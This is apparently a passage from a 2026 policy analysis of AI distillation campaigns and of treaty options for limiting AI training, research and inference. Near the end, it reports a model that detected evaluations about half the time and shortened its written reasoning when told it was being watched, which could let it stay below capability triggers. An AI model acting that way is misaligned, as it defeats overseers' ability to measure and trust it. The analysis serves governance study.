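| Company accused | Period | Exchanges claimed | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
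| DeepSeek | Reported in February | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 4 to 10 billion |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 230 to 575 billion |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 121 to 303 billion |

In February, Interconnects judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. The count for two weeks in July is 80 times higher, so that judgment may not hold for it. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or 30 to 75 billion tokens on the same assumption. That daily volume is larger than the whole Olmo 3 fine-tuning set, but less than 4 percent of what the example fleet produces in a day.

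These estimates probably overstate the amount of new training text. Z.ai, for example, sent over 3 million exchanges in ten days, but Anthropic says most of them were used to clean output Z.ai had already collected. Short exchanges, such as requests to grade an answer, would also use far fewer than 10,000 tokens.

The counts come from Anthropic, which benefits if governments restrict its competitors. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI support the general accusation but mention only "billions of tokens" across millions of exchanges, taken from four US companies' models since late 2024. Their advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out before GPT-5, so the list must either include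 later versions of DeepSeek's models or be wrong.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a much smaller campaign of attempts since July to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives the company's count as 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users over two days. Alibaba's claimed peak traffic would produce 16,000 requests in about eight minutes. OpenAI linked a core group of the users to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

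American companies have used competitors' output too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted in court to training xAI's models on OpenAI's output.

Even if the counts are ten times too high, they suggest that paid access can supply a fine-tuning set within weeks. The fraud in these cases got around Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers. A company in a permitted country could send the same requests openly, and a provider training on its own model's answers would not need an account.

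### Accounting for customers and outputs

A provider could verify the identity of its large customers, add up the use of accounts under common ownership, and ask whether customers intend to train on the answers. It could then look for suspicious patterns across requests that may seem harmless individually. Anthropic reports seeing variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs that the US agencies recommend watching for, including round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. A business whose coding agents run all night would show some of the same signs.

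Catching one set of accounts may not stop the customer. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another. In a June 10 letter to two US senators, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges in the campaign between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). The later total of 151 million overlaps with that period, so the two can't be added, but at least 122 million exchanges either came after June 5 or were missing from the first count.

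Some model developers buy logs of other people's conversations with a model and never contact its provider. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a gray market of resellers who get around identity checks and offer Chinese users access at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. They can afford this partly because they sell their users' conversation logs to model developers. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts bought from data vendors. A provider's records would show only the reseller's customers, many of them ordinary students and programmers.

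Customer accounting also misses the use of models whose weights are public. Anyone with enough chips can generate training data from them without going through a provider, as OpenThoughts did.

Audits would seriously intrude on privacy, because auditors would need customers' identities and possibly their conversations. Some customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no transcripts. Even the audited log that Larsen and Dean propose, which marks inference that feeds into training, leaves those transcripts out. An auditor would have to take the provider's word that nobody had copied them.

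According to Help Net Security, the agencies also suggest giving suspected distillers altered answers or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. This could make the data less useful, but it would also harm honest customers suspected by mistake. Recomputation would fail unless the provider told the verifier about every change.

### Retention limits

A treaty could require operators to delete transcripts quickly, which would also protect users' privacy, but the retention limit would have to be extremely short to prevent training. The example fleet would store about 63 trillion tokens at any time under a 30-day limit, and 88 billion under a one-hour limit, which is still more than four times the size of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set.

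Fast deletion would also conflict with recomputation, which depends on the stored records. One compromise would be to encrypt the records and split the key between the operator and the verifier, so that neither could read them alone. The operator could still copy the text before encryption, and customers could save the answers they receive.

### Checks at the training end

Output from permitted inference can improve a model's weights only if someone trains on it, so a verifier could require the operator of each declared training run to document the source of the run's data. The verifier could compare hashes of the training examples with hashes that network taps had recorded at serving sites. This would catch only exact copies, and developers routinely clean and rewrite model output before training on it. To search for similar text, the verifier would need access to both the training data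 and the customers' conversations.

A model may show signs that it was trained on another model's output. Lambert explains that Chinese models sometimes claim to be Claude because they learned from Claude's output. But this is weak evidence of deliberate distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* notes that reasoning text from AI models is now widespread online, so a developer could collect it by accident in an ordinary web crawl.

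A regulator could also count the compute used to generate the data toward the student's total. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes this compute, while Erben and colleagues would mostly exclude it. A teacher with a trillion active weights uses 4 × 10²² FLOP to generate 20 billion tokens, and training a student with 10 billion weights on those tokens takes only 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Counting both would raise the student's total 34-fold and bring the run above the draft treaty's approval threshold.

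But the student's developer may not know the teacher's size, so the provider would have to certify it. The NSA, CISA and FBI similarly argue that when DeepSeek published its training cost of $5.6 million, it left out the true cost of the data it distilled.

A rule would also need to specify how to count answers that the operator produced for paying customers anyway. If every saved answer counted, the example fleet would add about 4 × 10²³ FLOP a day and exceed the draft treaty's main limit of 10²⁴ in less than three days, even if no training took place. If only the tokens in the final training set counted, the compute used for rejected attempts would be left out. Reporting totals would reveal little about customers, but the verifier would need detailed records of the data to check them.

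Auditors inside the company could examine some of those records. They could see who has access to stored transcripts, which jobs read them, and what the company's own agents produce. Such an audit seems the best available check on an operator that trains on its own model's output, because there is no outside customer to investigate. But it would also expose source code, training methods and employees' prompts.

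Some output helps developers train models without ever entering a training set. According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude to develop reinforcement learning environments and work on model architecture, while SenseTime used it to write distillation software and monitor training runs. An audit limited to training data would miss this help, and auditors with a broader scope would have to decide when an ordinary coding request counts as AI research.

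An audit also covers only the company that agreed to it. An employee could carry 40 gigabytes of saved answers out on a small drive. If those answers reached an undeclared training site, the verifier would have to find that site by other means.

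## Whether limits should cover only pretraining or all AI compute

A limit on training runs does not restrict most of the work that a company's own AI agents do when they write training software and run experiments. Several proposals from 2026 would therefore limit AI research itself, or the inference that supports it. They differ mainly in how much of a company's computing they cover.

Larsen and Dean's proposal describes a hypothetical company that spends 64 percent of its compute on research that makes models more capable, 19 percent on serving customers, 4 percent on classifiers that detect misuse and 4 percent on other research. Another 7 percent sits idle, and 2 percent goes to customer inference whose output the company later uses for training.

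These accounts don't show how much of the research is pretraining. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, final training runs made up 9.6 to 22.6 percent of research spending. If the same held for this company, which uses 68 percent of its compute for research of both kinds, final runs would take 7 to 15 percent of its total compute. The table uses that rough estimate.

| Rule | Compute covered in the example | What it leaves out |
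|---|---|---|
| Cap on pretraining | Part of the 7 to 15% in final runs | Reinforcement learning, experiments and all inference for users |
| Cap on all compute that goes into a model | 9 to 17%, plus any research compute that generated training data | Experiments, and agents that do research |
| Limit on the share spent on capabilities | 66% | Research that customers do with the company's models |
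| Limit on all large-scale inference | 25%, plus the inference within research | Pretraining |
| Trigger based on measured capability | Nothing until a model passes the trigger | Abilities that the tests miss |

If half of the company's research compute were inference, such as rollouts and coding agents, the limit on inference would cover 59 percent.

### A rule narrow enough to check

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so verifying a complete ban required inspections. The United States asked for seven a year, and Khrushchev had offered three. The two governments signed a treaty that left out underground tests, and both kept testing underground.

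An article in War on the Rocks, a US magazine about security, uses this history to examine a similarly limited agreement on AI. Under it, the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and failing to declare one would be a violation. AI companies and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and could ask for access if the evidence suggested a violation.

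Both governments could keep training under this agreement, but each would get a warning before the other trained a much larger model, so neither would be as likely to be surprised and panic. This is less valuable than a cap, but rivals that both intend to keep training might accept it. But a government that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to give any warning.

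Even this modest rule requires intrusive checks. A monitor who confirms that a run stayed below the threshold might also learn how quickly a country can gather computing power for an emergency.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's hard-to-predict abilities, and that reinforcement learning and prompting mostly draw them out. If he is right, a cap on pretraining would control the stage most likely to produce abilities that surprise developers. Large pretraining runs also need many synchronized chips, which makes them easier to detect than most other AI work.

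OpenAI's recent models are evidence against relying on a cap that covers only pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI expanded post-training on a smaller model instead of pretraining a larger one. Post-training at that scale needs many experiments and a lot of good data, and competition left OpenAI little time for either. Developers would have time for both under a treaty that lasted for years.

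Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that companies did not have enough computing power in one place to do a much larger pretraining run efficiently. That shortage is now easing. A legal cap on pretraining would impose a similar limit, and developers would probably respond as they did before.

A cap on all the compute that goes into a model would prevent developers from avoiding the limit by moving work out of pretraining. Erben and colleagues and the existing laws already count compute roughly this way. But the count covers one model at a time. In the example, at least 49 of the 64 percentage points for capabilities research lie outside the final runs, and much of that goes to experiments that contribute methods but no weights to the finished model.

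### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that would cap training runs and ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They include the research ban because better methods would gradually make the cap ineffective.

A researcher can have a useful idea without any chips and test it on a very small model. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who would work beside the staff of laboratories and data centers and question them about their projects. These inspectors could make a large unapproved run hard to hide, but they would be less likely to notice a few people who kept a new algorithm to themselves.

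A ban on research would also conflict with calls for openness. Fist and colleagues want AI companies to publish more about which changes in data, algorithms and scale are driving progress, so that outsiders can tell how quickly AI research is becoming automated. The same publications could show other developers how to train more efficiently.

Limiting the compute available for research avoids some of these problems, because a regulator can measure chip-hours without judging each idea. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for internal research and development. The cap is meant to slow improvements in algorithms, since most of them need experiments.

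### Larsen and Dean's compute accounts

Larsen and Dean's proposal, published on November 17, 2026, would limit the share of compute that a company uses to make models more capable. In their example, a company under this limit reduces that share from 66 to 20 percent and increases the share for serving customers to 51 percent. The 66 percent includes the 2 percent of customer inference that feeds into training.

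Each company would first record all its computing, measured in chip-hours, in a database. Every entry would include the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. Research entries would also include the code and datasets, and inference entries would include the model's name and the number of tokens. The records would link any experiment launched by an agent to that agent, so an auditor could see how much research the company's agents had started.

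The company would then convert its chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the work into capabilities research and everything else. The company would also estimate its idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

Larsen and Dean define capabilities research broadly, as any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms, data generation, and training, along with the internal inference that supports them. They admit they can't define it precisely, but think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't get large capability gains from work that falls outside the definition. Meeting that condition may be as hard as finding a precise definition, because the same experiment can help researchers both control a model and make it more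 capable.

The company would publish its totals regularly, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that it had not counted as capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute used by such projects were mislabeled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabeled project about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). Readers would still have to recognize the mislabeled project from the company's description.

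An outside auditor would check the accounts. Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to financial filings or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect legal liability to make executives check their staff's figures more carefully.

Larsen and Dean don't think the basic version could verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. A company might do research on computers outside the accounts, or label capabilities research as something else. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent even under strong pressure to cheat, though they base that figure on reasoning about possible attacks rather than on a trial audit.

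If the error means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20 percent for capabilities could be using 26 percent. That is far below 66 percent, so the rule would still slow research considerably. But at a company with 100,000 H100s, the error would equal 6,000 chips, which could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days. The accounts are therefore much better suited to limiting a company's overall research than to ruling out a single forbidden run.

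Access for auditors is already a problem. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that AI companies are providing less of this access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Rival governments would have even more to protect, and each would have to trust records written by the other side's companies.

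### Inference as a regulated activity

None of the rules on training covers a finished model that does research, because its weights stay fixed while it reads papers, writes code, designs experiments and analyzes the results. The experiments may change the weights of other models, but many are too small to reach any size threshold.

Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from roughly zero in February 2026. "Led" means that Claude completed a complex task from start to finish on a simple instruction, under human supervision. A version of Claude made the ratings, and people checked them. Anthropic reports no case of Claude working fully autonomously.

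Pachocki expects the largest effect if AI begins to improve pretraining methods. He thinks pretraining research could make a sudden jump, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. Mathematics may be a poor guide, because researchers can check a proof without training a model, but need experiments to test a new training method. Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments, but says researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years.

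The philosopher Toby Ord warned in 2025 that heavy inference after training would undermine rules based on training compute, because the same model can do much more when run with more compute. He thought the effects would be harder to predict if developers used the extra inference during training, where a model might improve itself by learning from its own longer reasoning. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, has defended training compute as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine. Inference scaling weakens a filter less than it weakens a cap on training compute, because regulators can still test the chosen models with a large inference budget.

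A general limit on large-scale inference would cover the research agents, but it would affect ordinary users first. Suppose 30,000 agents each process 10 million tokens a day with the example model of 100 billion active weights. Together they use 6 × 10²² FLOP a day. The fleet of 100,000 H100s in the earlier example uses about 4 × 10²³ FLOP a day to answer customers, about seven times as much, so any size threshold low enough to cover the agents would also cover that fleet.

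A rule could instead restrict how companies use their new models internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that such a law might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, with an exemption for safety work.

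If a company finished a new frontier model every four months, a 90-day wait would require its agents to use the previous model about three quarters of the time. Anthropic's 14-day rule would require this only about an eighth of the time. Older models could still do research under either version, so the benefit depends on how much better the newest model is at research.

In the hypothetical company, a wait would affect only the part of the 64 percent that uses the newest model, and customers could use that model immediately. A verifier could not enforce the wait with power meters or network limits, because the forbidden work would look the same as permitted inference. The company would need records showing which model each agent used and which experiments it started. Larsen and Dean suggest verifying such delays with their database, which would contain both.

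Critics object to the proposal from both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, wrote that it gives too much power to a regulator nobody has made trustworthy and favors companies with large legal teams. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

### Limits that depend on capability

Fist and Khan would delay restrictions until there was evidence they were needed. Governments would define the point at which automated AI research posed severe risks. Companies that passed it would get government incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to either making further automation safer or spreading existing AI faster.

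This approach would impose little burden if the danger never arrived. But Fist and Khan say their strategy would be impossible without preparation. A trigger would be of little use if it were met before auditors and measurements were ready.

Measurements of capability have become harder to trust. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. A model could therefore stay below a capability trigger in tests and show greater capability afterward.

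The result also depends on how much inference the testers pay for. METR (2026) described a measure called the expenditure horizon, which compares the gains from spending more on AI agents with those from spending more on human labor. It uses research problems that people have already worked hard to optimize, and a continuous score instead of pass or fail, so smaller differences between models become visible. A treaty using such a measure would have to specify the inference budget, because a model below the trigger on a small budget might exceed it on a large one.

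Pachocki proposes limiting the base model's log-perplexity instead. This is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37 percent, and the score of 0.76 that Pachocki associates with the mathematics results corresponds to about 47 percent. He expects further major abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, which correspond to about 50 percent.

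Under his proposal, developers would agree not to pass a certain score until they had met a specific safety goal, such as finding a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set an initial limit or a date.

A limit based on the score would not loosen as training methods improved, as a compute cap would, because a developer with a more efficient method would reach the limit with fewer FLOP. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers the score to compute for this reason.

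OpenAI lists several problems with the measure. Most seriously, it misses gains from post-training, as the nearly flat scores between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 suggest. Scores also depend on the test data and on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Measuring the error per byte of text would remove the tokenizer problem, but developers would still need shared test data.

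OpenAI's main test set comes from its internal code, which it would be unlikely to give to a rival government's inspectors. A limit would also give developers a reason to seek a worse score, which they could get by submitting an earlier, weaker version of a model. The verifier would need its own test text and evidence that the developer had no better model.

### Costs to users and how fast each rule ages

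Rodriguez points out that caps on training or research would not take away tools that people already have. Users would lose future improvements, including possible benefits in medicine and science, which is one reason Amodei rejects a pause.

A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities could even improve existing services. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, so they would get 2.7 times as much compute if the total stayed the same. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a stricter version in which companies could enforce a temporary pause by using all their compute for inference. The rule would have to allow only inference for outside customers, since internal agents could otherwise continue the research.

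Amodei also worries that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. It concludes that US-only limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. A treaty that applied to both countries would reduce this loss, but only if each could verify the other's compliance.

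A fixed limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research would quickly become outdated as companies added chips. If a company's compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, then after about ten months 20 percent of the new total would equal 66 percent of the old one, and the company could do as much capabilities research as before the limit. A hard cap on the amount of research compute would prevent this, although each experiment could still become more productive.

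A fixed cap on the FLOP in a training run becomes looser as methods improve, and it loosens further during any wait for better verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that building secure controls into chips would take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely another four. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a run at the cap would by then achieve what takes about 400 to 6,500 times as much compute today. If research agents doubled the pace of those gains, the cap would become outdated twice as fast.

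Capability triggers don't become more lenient as chips and methods improve, but the tests they rely on become too easy for newer models. Pachocki notes that GPT-4 had largely saturated the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. A treaty based on such tests would need a technical body to replace them every year or two, and governments would have to agree on each replacement while their own companies were close to the limit.
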